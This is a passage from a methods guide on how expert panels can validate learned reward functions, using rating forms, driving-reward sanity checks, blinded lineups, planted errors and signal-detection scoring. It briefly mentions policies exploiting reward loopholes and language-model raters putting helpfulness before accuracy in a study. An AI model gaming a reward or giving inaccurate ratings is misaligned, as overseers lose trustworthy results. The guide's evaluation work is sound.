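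The researchers tested six patients with and without electrical stimulation of the spine. They report 88 correlations between the ideal and inferred rewards for the instructed directions, of which 47 were positive, close to what chance would give. All eight correlations for one patient were negative, including one of −0.999993 for moving backward with stimulation. A value so close to −1 might come from a reversed axis or from very few distinct data points, so the researchers should have checked for both before treating the correlation as a measure of recovery.

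Even a perfect inference might not have given a correlation of 1, because the ideal reward depended only on the direction of movement, while the inferred reward could also depend on position. Li and Burdick assumed that patients had preferences among poses as well as a wish to follow instructions. To set a realistic target, they could have simulated patients with known preferences and measured the correlation when the inference was right.

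### A rating form

A reviewer can complete a form like this for each feature:

| Item | Before seeing the reward | After seeing the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 (irrelevant) to 4 (essential) | Same scale, if the reviewer's view has changed |
| Direction | More is better, less is better, a middle range is best, or no expectation | Matches or does not match |
| Size | Acceptable exchange rates or thresholds | Inside or outside the range |
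| Overall rating | Leave blank | 1 (clearly wrong) to 4 (clearly right) |
| Confidence | 0 to 100 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Reason | One sentence | One sentence |

The form should require a reason for every rating, because approving an item takes less work than rejecting it if only rejections need a reason. Reviewers may approve a value outside the range they predicted, since people sometimes learn from a surprising result. The researchers should still count it as a failed prediction and publish the reviewer's explanation beside it.

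Relevance, direction and size need separate lines on the form because reviewers often agree about one but not another, as the three endocrinologists did with the insulin explanations. On a final page, reviewers can write what is missing from the reward and what undesirable behavior it might encourage.

### Eight checks for driving rewards

A reward can pass every line of this form and still be dangerous as a whole. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, propose eight checks for such problems. They developed them for rewards written by hand:

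| Check | Warning sign | Use with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of a result | Yes, with care |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive earns more than a better one | Yes |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts too much risk | Yes |
| Learnable loophole | A policy can collect reward without doing the task | Yes, after training a policy |
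| Missing attribute | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Yes |
| Redundant attributes | Two features measure the same outcome | Yes |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers changed the reward until the policy behaved well | No, but repeated refitting carries a similar risk |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount, the time step or the conditions that end the task | Yes |

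Knox and colleagues treat failures of the last three checks as warnings and failures of the others as actual problems. They expect all the checks except the one for trial-and-error design to work on learned rewards. The shaping check needs care because a learned weight on lane position may correctly describe a driver who likes the middle of the lane. The weight would then be a fault only if the reviewer were judging what a driver should want.

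"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" applies its sanity checks to hand-written rewards from 19 publications and examines ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten included enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway through a trip with one that stays parked, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher total reward.

The reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how easy this check is. It adds 1 for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which ranges from 0 to 1. Without the reward's smaller terms, a car that crashes halfway through a 1-kilometer trip earns about 500, and a parked car earns 0. The weight on damage has the right sign, so a sign test would not have revealed that the reward is higher for crashing than for staying parked.

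The indifference point measures how much risk a reward accepts. Let A be a crash, B staying put and C a successful trip, each with a total reward G. The indifference point is the probability of success p at which

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

One of the ten rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Suppose a crossing takes 10 seconds, a crash happens after 5, and a car that stays put waits for the 20-second limit. Without discounting, the totals are 0.5, −10.25 and −1, so

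p = (−1 + 10.25) ÷ (0.5 + 10.25) = 0.86

The reward therefore favors crossing even if the car crashes on nearly 14 percent of attempts. Few reviewers would know whether −10 is a reasonable penalty, but all would reject that crash rate.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. A clinical team could ask reviewers beforehand what risk of a serious complication they would accept for a faster recovery, then compute the risk that the inferred reward allows.

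### Verification tests at chosen situations

Reviewers can also check how a reward applies to particular situations. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on recordings of drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone, so a reward for stopping for people with dogs fits them as well as one for stopping for people or dogs.

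In the verification test, the demonstrator picks a situation, and the program shows the reward there and how much each feature contributes. If the dog contributes little, the demonstrator can see the problem even though the situation also includes a person. If the demonstrator rejects the explanation, the program offers explanations from other rewards that fit the recordings, and the demonstrator chooses the closest one.

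For a linear reward, each choice between two randomly generated explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average. Removing x percent of the possibilities takes about

log₂(1 ÷ (1 − x/100))

choices, or seven for 99 percent. This assumes that the demonstrator always chooses correctly. Practitioners often picked the worse reward in the Hungry Thirsty comparisons, so a real reviewer would need more choices and would sometimes discard the right reward.

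Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks and report no human participants. On most tasks, the method predicted preferences in new situations better than methods that used demonstrations alone. For linear rewards, the comparison method stopped improving after 128 demonstrations because more demonstrations did not cover the new situations either.

One type of explanation showed only the size of each feature's effect. On a task with lava and on the one with dogs, it showed which feature was important but not whether that feature was good or bad. Reviewers should therefore always see the sign of each effect as well as its size.

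Reviewers should choose the test situations before they see the reward, and include some that are rare in the records. If the reward is a computer program, as in the method of Sapora and colleagues, reviewers can run it on any situation they can describe.

### Counting approvals

Researchers who develop questionnaires, particularly in nursing, often summarize expert ratings with a *content validity index*. Experts rate the relevance of each question from 1 to 4, and the index is the share who give it a 3 or 4. The same calculation works for the overall ratings on the form. If five of six reviewers approve a weight, its index is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

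Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, correct the index for chance agreement. If six reviewers decided by flipping coins, the probability of exactly five approvals would be

6 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.094

The corrected index is

(0.833 − 0.094) ÷ (1 − 0.094) = 0.82

| Approvals out of six | Index | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
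| 4 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Polit and colleagues recommend a minimum index of 0.78. With three or four reviewers, an item reaches this only if everyone approves, so one careless rating can make it fail. With five to eight, an item can still pass with one rejection, so six is a reasonable panel size.

Researchers should name the index they use. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* used the content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to 1. Five approvals out of six give a ratio of only 0.67.

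They should report the index for each item as well as the average. If all six reviewers approve six weights but only one approves the seventh, the average index is 0.88, which looks excellent even though five of the six reviewers think the seventh weight is wrong.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A high index shows that reviewers approved an item, but they may also approve faulty items. The correction for chance does little to account for this because it assumes that a careless reviewer approves half of all items. If each reviewer approved 90 percent of items regardless of quality, at least five of six reviewers would approve a faulty item 89 percent of the time.

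Suppose instead that each reviewer approves 90 percent of sound items and 70 percent of faulty ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. At least five of six reviewers would then approve a sound item 89 percent of the time and a faulty one 42 percent of the time. If an item had a 50 percent chance of being sound before the review, getting at least five approvals would raise that chance to 68 percent. If the reviewers all made the same mistakes, six approvals would provide no more evidence than one, and the chance would rise only to 56 percent.

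Discussion makes reviewers' mistakes less independent. One confident senior doctor can persuade the others, and the index will rise whether or not that doctor is right. The researchers should therefore calculate the index from the ratings reviewers gave before they talked. Discussion is still useful because one reviewer may have noticed a reversed unit or a missing feature that the others overlooked. Comparing the ratings from before and after the discussion shows how many reviewers changed their minds, and their comments show whether they had a new reason.

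### Language models as raters

Some researchers have recently tried language models as additional raters, but for questionnaires rather than inferred rewards. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* used students' ratings of items from two personality tests as the baseline for the models. A model scored well by resembling the students, so the comparison could not reveal a mistake that the model and the students shared.

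In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, a panel of human experts and a parallel panel of language models playing experts rated questionnaires about trust between families and doctors. Every questionnaire's average index reached the usual threshold of 0.80 on both panels. This is encouraging, but panels that approved everything would have produced the same result. The study would have needed to include some deliberately poor questionnaires to rule that out.

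The same researchers also had trouble getting language models to follow instructions for a similarity calculation. In eight transcripts they found incorrect approximations, inconsistent answers and a tendency to put helpfulness before accuracy, so they used scores from a conventional algorithm instead. Newer models may follow such instructions better, and a team can easily check this by giving a model the same form several times.

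A language model can fill in the form, including the predictions, at little cost, and it may point out a missing feature that busy clinicians did not mention. Its ratings should go in a separate column and not count toward the human index. Six personas run on one model probably share most of its errors, so they are closer to one reviewer than six.

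## Blinding the review with decoys and planted errors

Reviewers who write down predictions still know, when they see the reward, that it is the real one and that the research team hopes they will approve it. Blinding removes that knowledge. If a team mixes the real reward with others whose origin it knows, it can also find out whether the reviewers' approval depends on the demonstrations and how often they catch faults.

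Nobody appears to have published a blinded review of inferred weights or cost maps, although one may exist under another name. The insulin study by He and colleagues came close, because its clinicians unknowingly received some shuffled explanations. A team that wants to blind a reward review has to borrow most of its methods from statistics, simulation and medicine.

### What a team can hide

| What to hide | How to hide it |
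|---|---|
| Which result is real | Mix it with decoys in a random order |
| Which method produced it | Use one layout, resolution and color scale for every method |
| What the researchers hope to find | Give neutral instructions, without the paper's abstract or the fit scores |
| What other reviewers said | Collect every form before any discussion |

The second row would have helped Chang and colleagues, who knew which model had produced each curve and excused odd results from their own model as artifacts.

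The person running the session can also give the answer away, so they should not know it either. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, suggest letting a program insert the real result at a random position. They admit that such precautions may seem excessive, but point out that they are routine in clinical trials.

Blinding can hide information that reviewers need. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) recommend removing axis labels, text and legends from plots, or making them generic, because they might bias the viewer. That works when the task is to notice a pattern, but a clinician can't judge a weight without knowing which feature it belongs to. A reward review therefore has to keep the names, units and scales and remove only clues to where the weights came from.

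Reviewers may still work out what the team has hidden. In *TherapyGym* (2026), which describes a system for training and testing therapy chatbots, one outside clinician rated 20 sessions without knowing which ten came from the original chatbot and which ten from a further-trained version. The average scores were 0.189 and 0.689, with standard deviations of only 0.012 and 0.036. With a gap that wide, the clinician could probably have sorted the sessions into two groups after reading a few. The ratings may still be right, but a team should ask reviewers at the end which items they thought were real, and why. Their reasons will show whether they responded to the content or to something irrelevant, such as a smoother texture.

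### Hiding the real map in a lineup

Buja and colleagues borrowed their main method from the police lineup. A computer makes 19 plots from data that lack the pattern of interest and places the plot of the real data among them at random. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data also lack the pattern, the viewer has only a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot.

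The method also works for maps. *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) shows six maps of cancer deaths in Texas. A computer made five of them by assuming that deaths in one place are unrelated to deaths nearby. A viewer who finds the real map provides evidence that the deaths form a geographic pattern.

For a learned cost map, the decoys can be maps refitted to shuffled demonstrations, for example with each driven path placed on the terrain of a different drive. Suppose a team hides the real map among five such refits and shows all six to five reviewers, who work alone. Asking which map best fits what the drivers wanted suits a face-validity review better than asking which map is the most different.

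Three of the five reviewers pick the real map. If the demonstrations had left no visible mark on it, each reviewer would have had a 1 in 6 chance of picking it. There are 6⁵, or 7,776, possible sets of answers. Exactly three reviewers pick the real map in 10 × 5² = 250 of them, exactly four in 5 × 5 = 25, and all five in 1. The probability of three or more is therefore

p = (250 + 25 + 1) ÷ 7,776 = 276 ÷ 7,776 ≈ 0.035

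The formula in Buja and colleagues mistakenly gives the probability of *at most* the observed number of picks, which would be 0.997 here. The calculation needs the probability of *at least* that number.

| Reviewers who pick the real map | p with 6 maps | p with 20 maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.023 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.035 | 0.001 |

With 20 maps, two picks are enough to bring the p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. Wickham and colleagues think one viewer can reasonably examine 20 plots, but a detailed cost map takes longer to study than a simple plot.

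### Why a shared lineup weakens the result

These probabilities assume that the reviewers choose independently, but five people who look at the same six maps don't. A strange bright stripe may lead all five to pick a decoy, or to pick the real map for a reason unrelated to the drivers. In the extreme case, reviewers with identical taste would always pick the same map, and all five would pick the real one 1 time in 6 by luck alone.

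In *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues adjust the calculation for decoys that differ in how much they catch the eye. A simple version for the example assumes that every way of dividing the reviewers' attention among the six maps is equally likely. The chance of three or more picks then rises from 0.035 to 0.083, which most researchers would no longer count as significant.

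The adjustment can be large in bigger studies too. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, report that 12 of 72 viewers picked the real plot out of 20, with a p-value of 0.0077. If the viewers had chosen independently, the p-value would have been about 0.0002.

A team can reduce the problem by giving each reviewer different decoys. In the example, this takes 25 refits instead of five. Even if all five reviewers had identical taste, they would all pick the real map by luck only 1 time in 26, because it would have to beat all 25 decoys. But they would still all see the same real map. The documentation for *vinference*, a software package for planning these experiments, also describes a design in which both the data and the decoys change every time. For rewards, a team could fit a separate map to each of several sites and show each reviewer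 a different site.

### What a correct pick shows

When reviewers pick out the real map, they show that the demonstrations changed it visibly, but the map could still be wrong. If the program had reversed every cost, the map might stand out from the decoys even more clearly than a correct one would. Asking reviewers which map best fits the drivers' goals helps catch such gross errors, but a map can pass this test just by looking better than five decoys that don't reflect the drivers' behavior.

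People can also notice a difference without understanding it. In *A Turing test for crowds*, Webster and Amos (2020) showed student volunteers films of real and simulated crowd movements. The students could reliably tell the two apart when they saw them side by side, but couldn't correctly identify the real one. They had an idealized view of how crowds behave, and real crowds did not match it. Experts may idealize their own work in the same way. An intensivist who imagines that colleagues follow the guidelines could prefer a decoy that follows them to an accurate account of what colleagues do.

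A failure to pick the real map does not show that the map is bad, either. The features may make every refit look alike, or the panel may be too small. Even if the real map were distinctive enough to give each reviewer a 50 percent chance of spotting it, three or more reviewers on a panel of five would pick it only half the time.

The reviewers' reasons can help separate these cases. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) says that one advantage of lineups over ordinary tests is that viewers can report what led to their choice. If three reviewers pick the real map because it assigns trails a low cost and the decoys do not, they have identified something that came from the drivers, which they would not have done by picking it for its lower noise.

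A lineup is also unnecessary if a calculation can answer the question. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, compared lineups with conventional statistical tests. According to Li and colleagues, viewers in that study detected the effect of a single variable about as well as the standard test did, and did much better when contaminated data violated the test's assumptions. In Li and colleagues' own experiment, on plots of what a model leaves unexplained, conventional tests reported a problem almost twice as often as viewers did, often for departures too small to see. A research team can check numerically whether the real fit beats the shuffled ones, but a lineup also tests whether the reviewers' judgment responds to what the demonstrators did.

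### Sessions made up almost entirely of decoys

Buja and colleagues also propose a session in which nearly every item is a decoy. They named it after the Rorschach inkblot test because it measures how readily a person sees meaning in noise. Wickham and colleagues give an example with nine charts that supposedly show how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. A computer drew all the scores at random, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, yet one chart seems to peak around 70 percent and another seems to show that few people scored between 20 and 30 percent.

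For learned rewards, the reviewer would see perhaps ten refits on shuffled demonstrations, one at a time. The share they approve would give the estimate needed earlier to calculate how much evidence an approval provides. Reviewers who knew that everything was a decoy would have no reason to look closely, so Buja and colleagues suggest including the real result with a known probability and telling the reviewer that it may appear. Airport scanners similarly insert images of bags containing guns, knives or bombs to keep staff alert.

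### Planting errors that matter

Refits show whether reviewers can recognize a reward that isn't based on the demonstrators' behavior. Most real faults are smaller, such as one reversed weight in an otherwise good list. A team has to plant faults of this kind to find out whether reviewers notice them.

| Planted error | Example | When it may change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign | More urine output becomes bad | A correlated feature carries the same information |
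| Swapped weights | Blood pressure and creatinine exchange weights | The two weights were nearly equal |
| Shifted threshold | The boundary for low blood pressure moves from 60 to 45 | Few patients have pressures in between |
| False obstacle | A patch of open grass gets a high cost | No useful route crosses the patch |

The last column matters because an error with little practical effect, such as the reversed glucose sign in Chang and colleagues' simulation, is a poor test of a reviewer.

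The team should therefore compute the best policy or route before and after each alteration. Suppose grass costs 1 per meter, and the planner can reach a goal by a direct route of 40 meters or a detour of 50 meters. The team adds a false obstacle that covers 4 meters of the direct route. If the obstacle costs 3 per meter, the direct route costs 36 + 12 = 48, so the planner still takes it. If the obstacle costs 10 per meter, the direct route costs 36 + 40 = 76, so the planner takes the detour. Both obstacles would show up on the map, but only the second changes the route. The team should also decide beforehand how large a change must be to count, such as a different treatment for at least 5 percent of recorded patients.

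The altered reward must also be worse than the original. If the fitted weight on urine output already had the wrong sign, as in Chang and colleagues' linear model, flipping it would correct an error instead of planting one. A team can avoid this by using simulated demonstrators whose reward it has set, or by altering only features whose correct sign nobody disputes. It also has to tell reviewers which question they are answering, because that determines what counts as a fault.

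Reviewers may find a planted error by comparing items instead of using their expertise. If they see ten copies of one list, each with a different alteration, each altered value will stand out because the other nine copies show the original. So the items should come from several fits, for example to different groups of patients or sites.

Editing can leave traces as well. A false obstacle with perfectly straight edges looks artificial, and so does a weight of exactly −0.5 in a list of numbers with four decimal places. The team should use the same tools to make harmless edits, such as a small change in cost that leaves every route the same, to some of the sound items. A reviewer who flags those items is reacting to the editing. *TherapyGym* describes a comparable check, in which packing the sessions with extra therapy jargon did not raise its scores.

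Planted errors can also vary in size. *Map LineUps* (Beecham, Dykes and colleagues, 2017) used a staircase procedure to find the smallest difference people could see between two maps. The difference shrank by one step after each correct answer and grew by three steps after each wrong one. The procedure settles where people are right about 75 percent of the time, because three correct answers then offset one wrong one. A team could shift a blood-pressure threshold in the same way and report how far it has to move before a clinician reliably notices. That would be more useful than a single hit rate, which depends on how obvious the team made its errors.

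### Scoring the reviewers

Suppose a reviewer judges ten faulty items and ten sound ones without knowing how many there are of each. Rejecting a faulty item should count as a hit only if the reviewer names the planted error or describes its effect. Li and colleagues mention an old name, Type III error, for rejecting something that is wrong but for the wrong reason.

The hit rate and false alarm rate both depend on how willing a reviewer is to raise an objection. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates that willingness from the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. It is the same quantity as the gap d between sound and faulty items in the earlier estimate for the Hungry Thirsty comparisons, and for single items the formula is

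d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. Two hypothetical reviewers can have the same d′ but different habits:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Sound items flagged | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
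| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Chance that an approved item is sound | 67% | 75% |
| Chance that a flagged item is faulty | 75% | 67% |

The last two rows assume that half of all items are faulty. Both reviewers are equally good at telling faulty items from sound ones, but an approval is more reliable when it comes from the strict reviewer, and an objection is more reliable when it comes from the lenient one. A team that mainly fears accepting a bad reward should ask its reviewers to be strict.

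If a reviewer flags all ten faulty items or none of the sound ones, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate, which turns ten out of ten into 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95 percent.

Unaltered items from real records may be unsound, but a reviewer's objection to one counts as a false alarm even if it is correct. The researchers should therefore read the reason for every false alarm and investigate the plausible ones. Simulated demonstrators avoid this problem, but their rewards may be simpler than those of real people.

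### How little a small panel can say

Six catches in ten give a hit rate of 60 percent, but the true rate could easily be much higher or lower:

| Faults caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45–74% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

Ten faults are too few to distinguish a reviewer who misses three quarters of them from one who catches nearly all. Even a score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true hit rate of 69 percent. The lenient reviewer's d′ of 1.09 has an approximate 95 percent interval from −0.1 to 2.3, so that reviewer might be unable to tell faulty items from sound ones. With 40 faulty and 40 sound items and the same hit and false-alarm rates, the interval would shrink to about 0.5 to 1.7.

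Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all judge the same items. Five people who each look at the same ten faults make 50 judgments, but all five will catch an obvious fault and perhaps none will catch a subtle one. The judgments are good evidence about those ten faults but weaker evidence about faults in general. It is better to prepare 50 faults and give each reviewer a different ten, perhaps with a few in common to show how much the reviewers differ.

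Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine faults remain. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors and find three genuine faults in the real reward, it perhaps has 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 genuine faults in total, two of them not yet found. With only ten planted errors, the interval for the catch rate gives totals from about 3 to 11. The estimate also assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but a missing feature or a reward that an agent can collect by standing still is probably harder to find than a flipped sign.

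### Telling a model's output from the real thing

Simulation researchers have long used blinded comparisons to judge behavior. Sargent (1984), in *A Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, credits Schruben (1980) with a statistical procedure for a Turing test in which experts try to tell a model's output from the real system's.

A hospital team could mix five recorded courses of treatment with five simulated from the inferred reward, and ask an intensivist to identify which are which. If the intensivist knew there were five of each and guessed, they would get all ten right 1 time in 252. The sorting task tests whether the reward produces realistic behavior, so it can't show whether the reward's weights are right.

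A model does well in a Turing test if the experts fail to spot it, so careless experts make a bad model look good, whereas in a lineup they make a good map look bad. A team that runs a Turing test therefore needs to include some simulated courses with known faults, to show that its experts would have noticed a poor imitation.

*GenECG* ran a similar test with its collection of synthetic heart tracings. Healthcare professionals saw 30 real tracings and 30 synthetic ones, without knowing the proportions, and decided which were which. The study covered areas where text might appear and let each person take part in only one round, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. Later rounds also included a confidence rating, which would be just as useful in a reward review.

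### Radiotherapy plans and real consequences

Blinded reviewers may still judge differently when their answers have no consequences. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments* (2021), a Toronto hospital network's account of a study by McIntosh and colleagues, describes a comparison involving 100 patients in which oncologists evaluated radiotherapy plans by a specialist and by a machine-learning program without knowing which was which. They considered 89 percent of the program's plans acceptable and preferred them to the specialist's in 72 percent of direct comparisons.

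Some of the patients had already finished treatment, so the comparison was only an exercise. Others were about to start and would receive the plan the oncologist chose. The oncologists picked the program's plan 83 percent of the time in the exercise but only 61 percent of the time when a patient would receive it. If the two groups were about the same size, as the overall rate of 72 percent suggests, a 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 39 percentage points.

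Simple prejudice against machines can't explain the difference, unless the oncologists could recognize the program's plans. Tom Purdie, one of the researchers, thinks doctors may judge differently when they feel that patient care is at stake. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a 2023 review, concludes that even blinded expert review may not predict acceptance in the clinic. (The review says that a third clinician judged the plans, while UHN says that the treating oncologists did.)

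The study measured preference, not accuracy, because nobody knew which plan was better for a given patient. Still, a reviewer who rates reward weights on a form is in the same position as the oncologists in the exercise. Asking reviewers whether they would let the reward guide the care of their own patients may help, but the question is still hypothetical. It would be better if reviewers knew that their verdict would decide whether the reward went on to the next stage of testing.

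### How blinded reviews go wrong

Decoys are often too easy to reject. Beecham and colleagues criticize map lineups whose decoys scatter values completely at random, and they propose decoys with a realistic amount of clustering instead. In real geography, nearby places resemble each other, so a viewer can reject a random decoy without knowing anything about the subject. In their experiments with 361 people recruited online, the ability to see differences in clustering varied with how clustered the maps already were, and irregularly shaped areas made the task harder.

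A decoy cost map with random values in every cell would fail in the same way. Maps refit on shuffled paths are better decoys because they keep the terrain, but they may still be blurrier or paler than the real map. Researchers can test for this by showing the lineup to people who know nothing about driving. If those people pick the real map as often as the experts do, the experts' choices are weak evidence that they used their expertise.

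Reviewers may also recognize data they have seen before. Buja and colleagues allow analysts to run a lineup on themselves only once, because afterward they will probably remember quirks of the real plot. An engineer who saw an early version of a cost map at a team meeting, or a clinician who has read a draft of the paper, has the same advantage. A colleague of the demonstrators can still take part if they have never seen a fitted version of the reward. The lineup should also come before the planted errors, because those show reviewers close copies of the real result.

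Tired reviewers miss more. At three minutes each, the 80 items that gave the narrower interval for d′ would take four hours, so a team would have to spread them over several sessions. *GenECG* showed everyone all 60 tracings in the same order, which makes it impossible to tell whether any poor results on the last ones came from difficulty or fatigue. Giving each reviewer a different random order solves that problem. Repeating a few early items near the end will show whether a reviewer's standards have changed.

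The team should tell reviewers at the start that some items contain deliberate faults, without saying how many. The warning makes reviewers more suspicious than in an ordinary review, so their measured hit rate is probably higher than usual. After the review, the team should tell them which items it altered and delete or clearly mark the altered files, so that nobody loads a map with a missing obstacle into a vehicle.

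## What to do when experts and learned weights disagree

When an expert objects to a learned weight, the weight may be a poor fit, the demonstrators may have acted on something that nobody recorded, their behavior may depart from their stated aims, or the expert may be mistaken. In the clinical studies described earlier, researchers mostly settled on whichever explanation sounded plausible, but a team can test these explanations instead.

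### Four causes and their tests

The team should first check that the reviewer has read the weight correctly. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, gives 40 examples of how economists get results with the "wrong" sign. In one, a family room appears to lower the price of a house. The result is correct because the comparison is between houses with the same floor area, so a family room leaves less space for everything else. An intensivist could misread a small weight on systolic blood pressure in the same way if the reward also includes mean pressure. Kennedy also mentions economists who spent a seminar explaining a wrong sign, then discovered that their software had reversed the coding.

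If the objection survives these checks, each cause has its own test:

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit | Fix the weight at the expert's value, refit the others, and compare both rewards on new records | Both fit about equally well |
| Unrecorded observation | Collect the missing information for a sample of cases and refit | The weight moves toward the expert's value and the fit improves |
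| Behavior departs from stated aims | Compare similar cases under different incentives or workloads | The weight changes although the cases are alike |
| Mistaken expert | Infer weights from the expert's own decisions on written cases | The expert's decisions produce the disputed weight |

If the expert's reward fits the records as well as the learned one, the records give no reason to reject it. In the ventilation study, for example, equal weights put far more weight on reintubation than the learned weights did, yet matched almost as many decisions. A clear difference in fit is harder to interpret, because a faulty method can favor the wrong reward. The team can check for this by simulating demonstrators who follow the expert's reward. If the method still produces the disputed weight, the method is at fault.

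Incentives and habit can make clinicians' behavior depart from their stated aims. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who refers a heart-failure patient to a cardiologist instead of starting a recommended drug. The referral may bring in extra fees, or the clinician may never have started that drug before. Either way, a reward inferred from the clinician's behavior would favor referral. If the preference disappears among similar patients when the clinic is paid for results, money probably explains it. Singh and colleagues developed their account at a company and have not yet validated it. A family doctor in *An ethnographic exploration of influences on prescribing in general practice* calls prescribing "definitely habitual" and describes always choosing familiar drugs.

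If a disputed weight also appears in the expert's own answers to written cases, fees and time pressure cannot explain it, because written cases remove both. The expert is then probably wrong about how clinicians decide. Determining whether the expert is wrong about how clinicians *should* decide requires data on outcomes. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared nurses' judgments with a model of the real risks. On written cases, the nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and systolic blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature. They weighted heart rate more appropriately in a clinical simulator, so some of an expert's apparent errors may come from the written format.

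### How much missing information would explain the actions

Often nobody can go back and collect what the demonstrators saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to estimate how much might be missing. In their example, doctors choose treatment A when blood pressure is low, which is 25 percent of the time, and treatment B otherwise. If the records omit blood pressure, an ordinary fit implies that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions are mistakes. The records are equally consistent with doctors who always choose correctly, using a measurement that wasn't recorded.

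Their method assumes that the doctors are nearly always right and looks for the smallest correction that would make their actions look optimal. The reward for giving treatment a to a patient with measurements x is

r(x, a) + κ₁(x)z₁ₐ + κ₂(x)z₂ₐ + …

Here r is a reward shared by all patients. Each κ is close to 1 when the measurements are near a particular reference point and close to 0 when they are far from it. The z values are corrections that apply to one patient's stay. The method has two phases:

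1. It sets every z to zero and fits r, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.
2. It freezes r and fits the z values to the decisions that r could not explain, with a penalty on their size.

The measure is the total size of the corrections, averaged over stays. In simulations where a walker turned left or right according to a hidden fact, it was 1.2. It was 1.1 when one hidden fact decided two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts decided them. The measure therefore followed the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions that information affected.

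Benac and colleagues then studied treatment for low blood pressure in 1,684 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV. They hid some of the recorded measurements to see how the result changed:

| Information given to the method | Actions matched, ordinary fit | Actions matched with corrections | Size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
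| All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding weak measurements barely changed the size, while adding all of them cut it by 59 percent. This is good evidence that the measure responds to information that matters for treatment. The rise to about 90 percent is much weaker evidence, because the method fits the corrections to the same decisions that they explain. With 30 reference points and four possible treatments, each stay has 120 adjustable values for an average of about 59 recorded steps. A close match is therefore unsurprising, even though the penalty pushes unneeded values toward zero.

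The remaining 5.63 has no natural unit, so a reader can't tell from it whether a lot is missing. Nor can a reader use it to separate missing information from error, because the method treats a doctor's mistake as something the records left out. Where the corrections fall may be more useful in a dispute. In a cancer simulation, the ordinary fit did badly around months 3, 9 and 22 when given only the time, and the method placed large corrections near those months. A hospital team could find where its own corrections are largest and ask clinicians what else they look at in such cases.

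Researchers need further assumptions to separate error from missing information. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) studied New York judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, and proved that unrestricted preferences or private information could explain any pattern of decisions. Rambachan's test therefore assumes that some facts, such as past pretrial misconduct, affect a judge's prediction but not the judge's preferences. It also requires limits on how often detained defendants would have missed court, which Rambachan derived from the nearly random assignment of judges. A judge has made a prediction mistake if a group the judge released missed court more often than the highest possible rate for a comparable group the judge detained. At least 20 percent of the judges made such mistakes. A hospital could run a similar test only with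 comparable assumptions and outcome data.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

An expert can be right to reject a pattern that is true of the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system learned readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a *lower* risk of death.

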